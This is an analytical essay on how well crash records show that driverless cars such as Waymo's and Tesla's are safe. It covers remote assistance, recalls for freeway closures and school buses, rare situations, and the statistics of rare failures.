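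A stopped driverless taxi can also delay a fire engine or an ambulance without causing a collision. If a patient died because of the delay, the crash rate wouldn't include the death. Waymo replies that it counts collisions in which another vehicle hits one of its stopped cars. That answers the objection about collisions but not the one about delays. Measuring the harm from delays would require data from emergency services.

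The result also depends on counting crashes per mile driven rather than per passenger mile. A taxi has to drive to each passenger, whereas someone with a private car usually starts at home. If half of Waymo's miles were empty, each passenger mile would take two miles of driving, and Waymo would have about 64% fewer injury crashes per passenger mile than the benchmark, instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't give its share of empty miles in its safety results, and half is only a guess based on the share of crashes involving empty cars.

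Driverless taxis could also lead people to travel more. Waymo argues that total driving would have to increase by more than 80% to cancel the safety benefit. That argument holds only if the taxis replace enough human driving. A ride that replaces a bus trip adds car miles without removing any, so it could increase crashes even if the taxi is much safer than a human driver.

### Why nobody can rank the other companies

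The 159 crashes that IIHS judged reportable included 50 involving General Motors' Cruise, ten involving Amazon's Zoox and ten involving other companies. These figures include crashes of cars that had a human supervisor. We can't tell from them which company was safest without knowing how many miles each one drove.

Companies must report their crashes to NHTSA, but not how far their cars drove or whether a person was supervising. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, and IIHS found that the other companies did not. Mileage from driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's FSD can't substitute for the missing driverless mileage, because a person supervises those systems.

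Companies don't identify driverless operation consistently in the reports. Waymo enters "None" as the driver type, while Cruise entered "Remote". When Jang selected only crashes marked "None" from 2021 to 2024, 455 of 456 were Waymo's. Including the remote category added 120 crashes, but a remote operator may have been driving the car directly in some of them.

The limited evidence about Cruise suggests that Waymo's results don't apply to every driverless car. Chen and Shladover found that Cruise's driverless cars in San Francisco had a significantly higher crash rate than the human benchmark, and that they also crashed more often than cars with a human supervisor. Cruise and Waymo operated in the same city, so the difficulty of driving there can't alone explain the difference.

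Better reporting would make these comparisons much easier. Companies don't have to publish their mileage, and one with a poor safety record has little reason to, so the public crash rates may come mainly from the safest operators. In a letter, IIHS (2026) asked NHTSA to require every company to report its monthly mileage by location. It also asked for a single up-to-date record of each crash and a clear distinction between remote driving and remote advice. Teoh and colleagues warn that reading every crash report by hand will become unsustainable as fleets grow.

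## How much of the driving record is owed to learning?

Waymo's crash record is the best evidence that a machine can drive more safely than the average person. But its taxis have lidar and stored maps, run software that can reject a planned path, and can call a person for advice. If these aids account for most of the safety, the record is weak evidence about what larger models, more data and reinforcement learning could achieve in work without such aids.

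### Waymo's system, part by part

Waymo used to rely on many specialised networks, such as one that detected pedestrians and another that detected when a light turned green. In August 2026, Waymo described a system built around a few large models instead.

| Part | Learned? | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras, lidar and radar | No, but learned models interpret the signals | Cameras read signs and traffic lights, lidar measures shapes, and radar measures speed and works in fog and heavy rain |
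| Detailed maps | Partly, because AI keeps them up to date | Give the car the road layout before it arrives |
| A few large models | Yes | Interpret the scene and propose a path |
| Vision-language model | Yes | Gives hints about unusual scenes, such as a police officer's hand signals |
| Validation layer | Partly | Rejects a path that breaks a physical limit or traffic law, or risks a collision |
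| Critic | Yes | Finds poor driving, on the road and in simulation, for engineers to correct |
| Release decision | No | People weigh the test results before new software goes into service |

Learned models do most of the driving. These cars could not drive through a city without learned models to recognise cyclists and pedestrians. The other parts of the system mainly reduce how much the models have to learn and prevent some of their mistakes from affecting how the car drives.

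Better sensors can lower the constant in the scaling formula. A network that has only camera images must learn to estimate distance from them, and its estimates will sometimes be wrong. Lidar measures distance directly, to within millimetres according to Waymo, and radar measures speed directly.

Maps work in a similar way. They supply the positions of lanes and junctions in advance, so the car's computer can devote its processing to whatever has changed, such as a detour or a temporary stop sign. Waymo also uses the maps to begin checking its system in a new city before carrying passengers there. But someone has to map each place first, so the record is evidence about driving on mapped streets.

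The vision-language model, which Waymo trains with Google's Gemini, is closer to what optimists about general-purpose AI have in mind. It can reason about scenes far outside the driving models' training data. But Waymo says it is too slow to control the car and has a poor sense of space, so faster models do the steering and braking.

The validation layer is the part most clearly meant to limit the learned driver. Waymo calls it non-negotiable and warns that a network that turns raw images directly into steering commands can fail in ways nobody can explain. But the layer is also "AI-based" and uses reinforcement learning, so learned software helps to judge whether a path would break the fixed physical limits and traffic laws. Waymo calls the layer independent without explaining whether it perceives the road separately from the driving models. If it relies on those models to locate people,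 it will approve a path through a pedestrian they missed.

Waymo gives no figure for how often the layer rejects a path, which makes it hard to judge how much of the record is owed to learning. If the layer intervened once in a million miles, the low crash rate would mostly reflect how well the learned models drive. If it intervened every mile, the models alone might crash more often than people do. To measure the layer's effect, Waymo would have to count the rejected paths and also simulate what would have happened if the car had followed them, because some would have been harmless.

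### What the remote assistants do

In his interview with Patel, Karpathy suggested that driverless taxis had not really removed the person, saying "we've moved them to somewhere where you can't see them." He admitted that he didn't know how Waymo's operation works. More detail came out in February 2026, when Senator Edward Markey sent seven companies questions about remote helpers.

The driverless-truck company Aurora was one of them. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) explains that the company's specialists can advise a truck but can't steer, brake or accelerate it. If nobody answers a request, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway.

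Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, describes much the same arrangement in Waymo's reply. Agents don't watch the cars. A car that encounters an ambiguous situation sends a request to whichever qualified agent is free, and usually gets an answer within seconds. The agent might check whether the car is clean or suggest a path around an obstacle. The car keeps driving itself in the meantime and can reject the advice. A specialist team in the US can also move a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but as of February the team had done so only in training.

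Remote agents take seconds to help, which is too slow for most emergencies, so they deserve little of the credit when a Waymo brakes for a child. They may still prevent crashes earlier, because a car that can stop and request help doesn't have to find its own way through a confusing road closure. The crash record can't show how often the car would have made a mistake without that help.

Waymo has too few remote agents for them to be secretly driving its cars. In February 2026, about 70 were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000, or one for every 43 cars. The fleet drove over four million miles a week, about 340 miles for each hour an agent worked. An agent who drove a car remotely at 20 miles an hour for a whole shift would have covered only about 6% of that distance.

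These numbers don't rule out frequent advice, though. If an answer takes 30 seconds, 70 agents could handle a request about every three miles, or three or four per ride. The true rate is probably much lower, but nobody outside the companies knows. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, reports that all seven companies refused to say how often their staff help. Markey then asked federal safety officials to investigate, according to Axios's *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

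McNamara calls the number of requests immaterial because a car may request help even when it could confidently proceed, and it resolves the vast majority of requests itself before an agent answers. That is a fair objection to counting requests, but Markey had also asked how often human input changed what the car did, and the objection doesn't apply to that figure. Waymo treated it as a trade secret too, and says only that requests per mile have fallen materially over time.

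Remote advice can also cause errors. Markey's office cites a federal investigation of a Waymo that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended, after a remote agent gave it wrong information. Waymo designed the car to refuse unsafe suggestions, so both the agent and the safeguard failed. We can't tell from one case how often this happens, but it is a reason not to treat the car and the remote agent as independent checks.

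When a Waymo car can't move at all, the specialist team that deals with collisions and the police also arranges towing. People the company doesn't employ do some of the work. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation which found that the cars disrupt emergency responses and cause problems that city agencies are still struggling to handle. These people's work doesn't appear in the crash record either, although the service depends on it.

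### Tesla relies more heavily on learning

Tesla relies more heavily on data. Its cars use cameras without lidar or radar, and an end-to-end network, trained as a whole, turns the images into driving commands. Because ordinary drivers use FSD, Tesla can collect far more driving data than a taxi company. Particle News reported that FSD users were adding about 29 million miles a day when their total passed 10 billion in May. At that rate, they cover more miles in ten days than Waymo's taxis had driven without a driver in total by June.

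Tesla reports one major crash per 5.3 million miles with FSD, compared with one per 660,000 for the average US driver. Researchers dispute the comparison because Tesla counts FSD crashes differently from those of average drivers, and its customers use FSD more on highways, which are safer. Driverless taxis are a better test because they have no supervising driver.

Their record is still short. Tesla started its taxi service in Austin in June 2025 with a safety monitor in each car, and began removing the monitors in January 2026. The first unsupervised rides in Dallas and Houston came in April, according to Tesla's *TSLA Q1 2026 Update* (2026). *Tesla Robotaxi passes 2.4 million paid miles* (Juurikas, 2026) reports that Miami, Orlando and Tampa followed in July, while cars in the San Francisco Bay Area still had a safety driver. The Standard reported that an analyst on Tesla's July earnings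 call asked why the number of vehicles was still "in the dozens".

By the end of September, Tesla's cars had driven nearly 2 million miles without a monitor, less than 1% of Waymo's total. The mileage comes from *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), published in a newsletter very critical of Tesla. The article also counted 24 driverless crashes in Tesla's reports to NHTSA, or about one per 83,000 miles. That rate can't be compared with the human rate of police-recorded crashes, because Tesla's reports, like Waymo's, include very minor contacts.

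An earlier, widely repeated comparison has the same problem. Fortune (2026) divided an estimated 800,000 miles by 14 crashes to get one crash per 57,000 miles, about four times the rate of minor collisions that Tesla gives for the average driver. There was also a monitor in the car for most of those miles.

Injury crashes would be a better measure, but there are hardly any to count. Motorhead mentions one driverless Tesla crash that put someone in hospital. If that was the only one with an injury, Tesla's rate is 0.5 per million miles, slightly below Waymo's 0.67. But with a single event, the 95% range runs from about 0.01 to 2.8, which includes both Waymo's rate and the 2.49 that Waymo estimates for human drivers in Los Angeles. So Tesla's driverless cars could be as safe as Waymo's or no safer than an ordinary driver.

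Neither Tesla's publicity nor its critics' headlines help much to narrow this down. Compton (2026) reported in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* that the company's AI chief made that claim in July, about more than 380,000 miles. Motorhead counts nine driverless crashes between May and July, so the claim depends on what "notable" means.

In November, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) covered eight crashes in the first two months of the Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built taxi. But Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* (2026) notes that only four happened in driverless service, all at about 5 miles an hour or less. The two that caused injuries happened during high-speed tests with a test driver in the car.

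The taxis' driverless crashes per mile seem to have fallen by about half, because total mileage grew faster than crashes did, from about 380,000 in late July to nearly 2 million. Motorhead also argues that the taxis are getting worse, but it relies on the number of driverless crashes a month, which rose from three to nine in August and six in September. With so few crashes, the fall in the rate could be due to chance, or it could be an artefact of the mileage figures. When Tesla's total reached a million in September, a reader of the news site Electrek suspected that the company had begun to include Cybercab driving it had not counted before.

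Tesla's remote staff can do more than Waymo's. Karen Steakley, a policy director at Tesla, wrote in the company's reply to Markey that remote staff may drive a car themselves, at up to 10 miles an hour, when everything else has failed. This avoids the wait for a first responder or a Tesla employee to recover the car.

Remote driving has also caused crashes. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, describes a July report from Tesla that formally classed a crash as a remote operator collision. Motorhead found five crashes in which a remote operator was driving, three of them since safety monitors began to leave the cars. In four of the five, the car had stopped or couldn't continue by itself. None of the more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox since 2021 describes such a crash.

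It isn't obvious how to count these five crashes when judging the learned system. A person was steering, so the network didn't cause them. But the person was steering only because the network had got stuck, and leaving the crashes out would hide that kind of failure. Tesla recorded its automated system as engaged in all five.

### Two companies, many differences

Tesla's experience is fairly strong evidence that the amount of data is not the main obstacle. By September, Tesla had driven about two million miles without a driver, after ten billion supervised miles. Waymo had collected much less data and driven over a hundred times as far without a driver. This fits what Jeon and colleagues found, that more recordings of ordinary traffic mostly teach a network about ordinary traffic.

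Tesla's slow start is weaker evidence against learning itself. How many driverless miles a company logs depends on how much risk it will accept as well as how good its software is, and Musk says Tesla is limiting its pace to avoid harming anyone. The service is also growing quickly from a small base. If Tesla drove a hundred million miles without a driver and had as few injury crashes as Waymo, that would show that cameras and an end-to-end network are enough, at least with remote staff on call.

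Waymo draws a stronger conclusion about sensors than its evidence allows. It writes that after 200 million miles "the data is clear" that safe driverless service at scale takes more than cameras. But all those miles were driven with lidar and radar as well as cameras, so they show that the combination works but can't show that a car without lidar would have failed. Tesla's difficulties don't show this either, because Tesla also differs from Waymo in its maps, software and years of driverless experience.

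In Chen and Shladover's study, Cruise's cars crashed more often than human drivers, although they also had lidar, radar, detailed maps and remote staff. These are therefore not enough to make a car safe. Safety must also depend on how well the learned models drive, or on how carefully the company tests them and decides where to use them.

The crash record supports the claim that learned models can do the driving inside a carefully engineered system, but it doesn't show that more training could have replaced the rest of that system. Waymo could test this by running its current software in simulation without the lidar data, then without the map, then without the validation layer, and counting the collisions each time. The differences between the runs would be much better evidence than a comparison of two companies, even though simulated crash rates are not the same as real ones.

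## Why do rare and unfamiliar situations remain the hard part?

Waymo's learned models drive well in everyday situations but have more trouble with very rare ones, such as a mattress sliding off a lorry or a police officer waving traffic through a red light. Engineers call these rare situations the long tail, because a chart that ranks driving situations from most to least common trails off in a long, low line. Each situation in the tail is rare, but there are so many of them that a fleet meets one fairly often.

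Many rare situations are unusual combinations of ordinary things. With 100 common conditions, such as rain, roadworks or a stopped bus, there are 4,950 possible pairs and 161,700 possible groups of three. A developer can train a network thoroughly on each condition and still have data on only a small share of the combinations.

### How much is still unseen?

We can estimate how often a fleet will meet new kinds of situation, even though nobody can list them in advance. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the method from their wartime codebreaking. If a log contains *N* events, and *n*₁ kinds of event appear in it exactly once, the chance that the next event will be of a new kind is about *n*₁/*N*. The formula comes from treating each logged event in turn as if it were the next one. That event would be new if its kind appeared nowhere else in the log, which is true of exactly *n*₁ of the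 *N* events.

Suppose a company has driven 100 million miles and logged 10,000 unusual events, or one every 10,000 miles, and 500 of those events were the only one of their kind. About 5% of its next unusual events will then be of a kind its cars have never encountered, or one every 200,000 miles. At that rate, a fleet driving four million miles a week, as Waymo's did in February 2026, would encounter about 20 new kinds a week.

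If the tail is heavy, this chance falls slowly as the miles accumulate. The table uses the heavier of the two tails tested in *Effective Frontiers*. With that tail, ten times as much data reduces the share of unseen situations by a factor of only about 1.7.

| Miles driven | Odd events logged | Share of odd events that are new | Miles between new kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 10,000 | 5.0% | 200,000 |
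| 1 billion | 100,000 | 2.9% | 340,000 |
| 10 billion | 1 million | 1.7% | 580,000 |

If the fleet were ten times as large by the time it reached a billion miles, it would encounter about 118 new kinds of situations a week instead of 20. The company would have far more of them to deal with, even though each passenger would be less likely to meet one.

How much this matters depends on what the car does when it meets something new. In the first row, if one new kind of situation in ten led to an injury, there would be one such injury every 2 million miles. Waymo has an injury crash from any cause about every 1.5 million miles, so new situations would account for a large part of its injury crashes. If only one new kind in a thousand led to an injury, the effect on the crash rate would be hardly noticeable.

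The estimate also depends on how finely the company sorts its events, since a sofa and a mattress in the road could count as one kind or two. More seriously, the estimate is valid only if future miles are like past ones. When a company starts driving on freeways or in a snowy city, its old log is a poor guide to what its cars will encounter.

### The curse of rarity

Henry Liu and Shuo Feng describe a related problem in *Curse of Rarity for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024). Dangerous events, even of kinds that developers already know about, are so rare that almost all driving data contain no information about them.

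Rarity makes these situations hard to learn from. Training usually adjusts a network slightly after each small batch of examples. Suppose a dangerous situation appears in one clip in a million and each batch has 1,000 clips. About 999 batches in 1,000 will not contain it, and a batch that does will overrepresent it a thousandfold. For a situation with frequency *p*, the random error in a batch of *n* clips is about 1/√(*np*) times the true signal. Here the error is about 32 times the signal, and reducing it to a tenth of the signal would take a batch of 100 million clips.

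The problem gets worse with each added nine of reliability, such as going from 99.9% to 99.99%, because the fleet has to drive ten times as far to record the same number of failures. Developers can compensate by searching the fleet's recordings for dangerous moments, but only for dangers they already know to look for.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025. On 11 April 2026, one of its cars in Phoenix drove past a ramp closure sign and into a planned construction zone. Five more such events followed on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' response to closures. Then on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction.

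Waymo gives two causes in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The software sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and in June recalled all 3,871 cars that could drive on freeways without a driver. For Waymo, a recall means notifying the regulator and updating the software.

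Waymo only promised improvements in the version that NHTSA received on 17 June, but by 2 July it could describe what it had changed. The new software recognises construction zones better, gives them more weight relative to other hazards and slows the car when it may be in one. It also responds better to emergency vehicles in those zones. Beyond the software, Waymo improved how it identifies planned closures and gave remote agents more ways to help a car that has entered one. Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June, and every driverless car had the update by 29 June.

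The cars entered closed lanes again in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. On 5 November, three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a car on Interstate 280 tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down.

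California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. According to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), the DMV called them an "imminent hazard" because they kept entering zones where people were working. The ban will stay in place until Waymo shows it has fixed the problem. Waymo also stopped freeway rides in its other markets, but its cars still drive on city streets in all its markets and are tested on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel.

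On 19 November, Waymo filed two more recalls, each of which appears to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. One concerns closed freeway lanes. As of 30 November, Waymo was still developing a software fix for that problem and was keeping the cars off freeways.

The other recall concerns police hand signals. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that it came after a collision. A car had followed an officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped, so the car apparently moved off once it could no longer see the officer. A human driver would normally remember the signal. Waymo had updated the cars by 6 November, before it filed the recall, to improve how they respond to manual directions at intersections.

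Potter quotes Waymo calling the freeway episodes "largely isolated incidents" in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. But TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* had pointed out in June that construction zones are a daily feature of American freeways, which is a good reason not to treat roadworks as a freak event. The particular combinations that confused the cars, such as a gap in a line of cones next to some other hazard, may still have been rare.

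It is also hard to tell how much the June fix achieved. The filings list 13 events before it and the new recall lists 11 after it, but neither count comes with freeway mileage. If the service grew several-fold in between, the cars may have become much less likely to enter a closed lane per mile driven. The DMV didn't need the mileage to conclude that the fix had not ended the problem.

### School buses, floods and a power cut

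In the US, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus while its red lights are flashing. Waymo's cars did this, but they also had a feature to keep them out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. In August 2025, the company released software with a new way of predicting what other road users will do. Waymo explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that the new predictions sometimes led a waiting car to treat itself as an obstruction and drive on while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

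NHTSA opened an investigation that October after a Waymo car stopped for a bus, then drove around it and passed near students who were getting off. NHTSA later asked Waymo about a letter listing 19 illegal passes in Austin. Waymo's November 2025 update stopped its cars from prioritizing other vehicles' progress over waiting for the bus. But NHTSA opened a new inquiry in November 2026 into whether that update had failed, because most of the violations it knows of happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix.

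In the school-bus fault and some of the freeway incidents, the software followed a sensible priority, such as getting out of a bus's way or avoiding hazards, when another priority should have overridden it. Training on more buses or more cones may not be enough to prevent this. The developer also needs examples in which two priorities conflict, and there are many more possible conflicts than priorities.

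On faster roads, Waymo's cars might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop, even if they might be unable to cross it, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). While Waymo worked on a permanent fix, it updated its maps and tightened the weather limits on its service. NHTSA says that every affected car had this interim update by 20 April 2026. Like the freeway pause, the update made the service safer by restricting where and when the cars could drive. It did not make them better at handling flooded roads.

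Waymo's cars had trouble in the San Francisco power cut of December 2025 mainly because so many of them met a familiar problem at once. Waymo said afterwards that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop and had crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But the cars sometimes request confirmation from a remote agent, and so many requests arrived at once that some cars had to wait, which added to the congestion. If 1,000 cars each needed a 30-second answer at the same moment, the 70 agents that Waymo had on duty in February 2026 would take about seven minutes to get through them.

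### Which of these failures hurt people?

Waymo says none of the eleven autumn incidents on closed freeway lanes involved a collision or an injury. It also knew of no collisions from the school-bus fault when it filed that recall, although police had issued 12 citations. These failures therefore don't raise the injury-crash rate, which is why Waymo can have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and still lose access to California's freeways.

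Eleven freeway incidents without an injury are weak evidence that such incidents are safe. If each had a one-in-four chance of injuring someone, there would still be about a 4% chance that none of them did. The people behind the cones have little protection other than the closure, so a regulator has good reason to act before anyone is hurt. Waymo argues that its cars could still detect and avoid people while passing the buses. That probably lowers the risk, but a child who runs out from in front of a bus may leave the car too little time to stop.

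Waymo's cars sometimes injure people. In January 2026, one struck a student near an elementary school in Santa Monica. The NTSB, which investigates serious transport accidents in the US, reports that the student had minor injuries and did not need an ambulance. It has not yet determined the cause, so it is too early to call the crash a failure to handle a rare situation, especially since the developers certainly anticipated children near schools.

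Obstruction is a third kind of harm, and it mostly affects people who never chose to ride in the car. SFist (2026), summarising CNN's investigation, reports that San Francisco police are frequently called to help with stalled cars. Operators have also asked for welfare checks on passengers who didn't get out, some of whom turned out to be drunk and asleep. In a lawsuit, a cyclist alleges that she suffered brain and spinal injuries after colliding with Waymo cars that were blocking a bike lane.

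### One blind spot in every car

When seven cars make the same kind of mistake in the same region on the same day, the mistakes probably have a common cause. Waymo's cars of the same generation run essentially the same software, so if one would misread a line of cones, the others probably would too.

Suppose a fleet has 4,000 cars, and training a driving system has a one in a thousand chance of leaving it with a dangerous blind spot for some unusual kind of fog. If the cars had all learned separately, as human drivers do, about four of them would have the blind spot. If they all run the same software, there is a 99.9% chance that no car has it and a 0.1% chance that all 4,000 do. The average is four cars in both cases, so an average failure rate doesn't distinguish them. But if the shared software has the blind spot, the first morning with that kind of fog could cause crashes all over the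 city.

Human drivers share weaknesses too, which is why fog causes pile-ups and people keep driving into floodwater. But they differ in eyesight, caution and experience, so some will slow down in time. Copies of one network lack this variety, and safety checks with the same weaknesses don't add it.

Because the cars run identical software, one correction can also reach all of them. Waymo decided on 30 October 2025 to release its school-bus fix early, and it updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. A road-safety campaign could not change the habits of 3,000 human drivers that quickly, or confirm that every driver had changed.

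The harm a shared fault does before it is fixed depends on how often it causes an accident, how far the fleet drives each week and how many weeks the fix takes. For the school-bus fault, 56 days passed between the first known event and the last car's update. The fleet was driving about two million miles a week, so it covered roughly 16 million miles in that time. A fleet ten times larger would cover 160 million miles in the same period. The company would have to find and fix faults ten times faster to keep the harm from each one constant.

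Updates can introduce faults as well as remove them. Waymo's feature for giving way to priority vehicles had existed for some time, and the trouble began only when the company changed the prediction software around it. Developers usually limit this risk by sending new software to a few cars first. But the first known school-bus event occurred on 22 September, after most of the fleet had received the update. A few cars may not drive far enough in a trial to encounter the rare situation that reveals a fault.

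### Do networks fail outside their data?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of deep learning, argues that these problems come from how neural networks learn. He holds that a network generalises well between the examples it has seen and badly beyond them. In his view, more data of the usual sort will never make a network dependable, because the world keeps producing outliers.

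In *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (1998), Marcus trained a small network to copy binary numbers. All of its training examples were even numbers, which end in 0 in binary. It copied new even numbers correctly, but it typically turned 1111 into 1110. A person would see at once that the task was to copy the input. Because every training example ended in 0, training had only ever pushed the last digit of the network's output towards 0.

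Marcus's essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022) describes a Tesla using FSD that encountered a person holding a stop sign in the middle of the road. The car recognised neither the person, whom the sign partly hid, nor the sign, which was not in its usual place, and the human driver had to take over.

Taken literally, the claim that networks only interpolate is wrong. Randall Balestriero, Jérôme Pesenti and Yann LeCun argued in 2021 that with more than about a hundred input dimensions, a new example almost never lies between the training examples in the geometric sense. A photograph has many thousands of dimensions, yet networks recognise new photographs well. Success depends on whether the new case resembles the old ones in the features the network has learned to use. A weaker form of Marcus's argument still holds, because a network can fail when a new situation depends on a feature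 its training did not require it to learn.

The remaining disagreement is easier to see if the risk from novelty is split into three factors:

failures from novelty per mile = odd events per mile × share that are new × chance of failing on a new one

Optimists expect simulation and fleet data to reduce the second factor, and general reasoning to reduce the third. If Marcus is right, the third will stay high unless developers change how the systems work.

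There is evidence that simulation helps with some rare situations. Rowe and colleagues report that self-play produces many dangerous interactions that are extremely rare in recordings of human driving, and that their network improved in proportion to the amount of self-play. But a simulator that represents road users as boxes can't teach a car what an officer's raised hand means, even if it can produce a rare manoeuvre by a familiar kind of vehicle.

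The best evidence that fleet data helps with unfamiliar situations is that Waymo's advantage in injury crashes hardly changed over its latest 100 million miles. If unfamiliar situations were injuring many people, that advantage should have shrunk as the service expanded, though many of those miles were probably on streets where the cars had often driven before. The recalls suggest that fleet data is not enough. Waymo's monitoring found the school-bus and freeway faults within days or weeks, but similar incidents continued after fixes aimed directly at each fault.

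There is less evidence on general reasoning. Waymo's vision-language model is meant to help with unusual scenes such as police hand signals, and problems handling those signals have now led to a recall. The recall doesn't prove that the model failed, since it may have interpreted the officer's signal correctly before another part of the software dropped the instruction.

The most useful evidence would be a company's record of what its cars did the first time they met each new kind of situation, before anyone retrained them on it. If the share of failures in these first encounters fell from one year to the next, the systems would be getting better at handling unfamiliar situations in general. If only the overall crash rate fell, the company would just be training the cars to handle rare situations one at a time.

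## How much evidence would show that a learned system is safe enough?

Waymo discovered that its cars had trouble with school buses and closed lanes only after putting them into service. A regulator would rather know about such problems beforehand, but may have only a short record with no serious failures. Even that record puts a plausible upper limit on the failure rate.

If each trial, such as a mile of driving, fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of a clean record over *n* trials is again (1 − *p*)ⁿ. We can rule out, with 95% confidence, any value of *p* that would make such a record less than 5% likely. The limit is the value for which

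(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For a small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A machine that has treated 300 patients without a serious error could still have a serious error rate of one in a hundred treatments.

To find how long a clean record has to be, divide three by the target rate.

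| Failure | Human rate or target | Failure-free exposure needed |
|---|---|---|
| Police-reported crash | 190 per 100 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| Reported injury | 77 per 100 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| Road death | 1.2 per 100 million miles | 250 million miles |
| One catastrophic failure condition in an airliner | 1 per billion hours | 3 billion hours |

A single aircraft would need about 340,000 years to fly three billion hours. If the average flight lasts two hours, all the world's airlines together would need nearly 40 years, and no design stays unchanged that long. Manufacturers can't test for the billion-hour figure directly, so they have to support it by analysing parts and faults.

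Kalra and Paddock did this calculation for driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). They used a human death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, so the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. The distance is a minimum because it assumes that nobody dies. Measuring a death rate to within 20% takes about (1.96/0.2)², or 96, deaths. At the human rate, the same fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years.

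Their arithmetic has held up better than their assumption of a 100-car fleet. GlobalSpec quotes Paddock as saying that no developer at the time had logged more than about 1.3 million miles. Waymo has now driven about 200 times as far without a driver, and at four million miles a week it covers 275 million miles in 16 months. But it drove those miles in public traffic, mostly as a taxi service, so the evidence came after the decision to release the cars.

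### Deaths in Waymo's first 271 million miles

At 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, about three people would have died over the 271.3 million miles Waymo has driven. In *Has a Waymo Car Ever Caused a Fatal Accident?*, the Texas injury lawyer Reyes (2026) counts three fatal crashes involving Waymo cars up to August 2026. Two happened within the period the mileage covers, which ends in June.

In January 2025, a speeding vehicle in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars that included an empty Waymo, and a passenger in another car died. Shaban, of NBC Bay Area, attributed no blame to the Waymo, and the company's filing with NHTSA (2025) lists its speed as zero. According to Waymo, that September a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo that had slowed to 8 mph to turn into a parking lot, and a second vehicle then hit the rider.

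The third crash happened in Dallas in August 2026. An SUV struck a pedestrian and threw him into the path of an empty Waymo, which had already slowed when it touched him at about 5 mph. EVwire reports that police said nobody was at fault. None of these accounts is a formal finding, but in all three crashes another road user seems to have started the fatal sequence.

Two deaths in 271.3 million miles is 0.74 per 100 million, which is below the human rate, but the estimate is very uncertain. Two or fewer deaths would occur only 2.5% of the time if the true average over that distance were 7.2, and two or more would occur only 2.5% of the time if it were 0.24. The 95% confidence interval is therefore 0.24 to 7.2 deaths, or 0.09 to 2.7 per 100 million miles, which includes rates from a tenth of the human rate to twice that rate.

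Adding Dallas changes the estimate a lot. If Waymo drove four million miles a week from June, it had driven about 307 million miles by the end of August. Three deaths over that distance give a rate of 1.0 per 100 million miles, with a range of 0.2 to 2.9. The number of deaths may have grown since then. *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3* (Wong, 2026) reports a November crash involving two Waymo cars that left one person with life-threatening injuries.

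The national death rate is also a crude benchmark. It includes fast rural roads, which makes human drivers look worse than they would on Waymo's streets. But it also spreads each death over the mileage of every vehicle in the crash, whereas the San Francisco death counts fully against Waymo. If fatal crashes involve 1.5 vehicles on average, the expected number for human drivers is closer to five than three. Even then, a system only as safe as human drivers would have two or fewer about 13% of the time by chance.

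One could count only the deaths that Waymo's cars caused. If they caused none before July, the rule of three puts their rate below 1.1 per 100 million miles, barely under the human rate of about 1.2. But the human rate would also have to include only deaths that drivers caused, because pedestrians and cyclists cause some road deaths themselves. If drivers cause 80% of road deaths, the comparable human rate is about 0.96, and Waymo's record can't yet rule out a rate that high.

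The evidence about fault is better for less severe crashes. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in another 24 someone ran into it in some other way. Fault was mixed or unclear in four of the remaining six. These descriptions come from Waymo's reports, so they probably lean in its favour.

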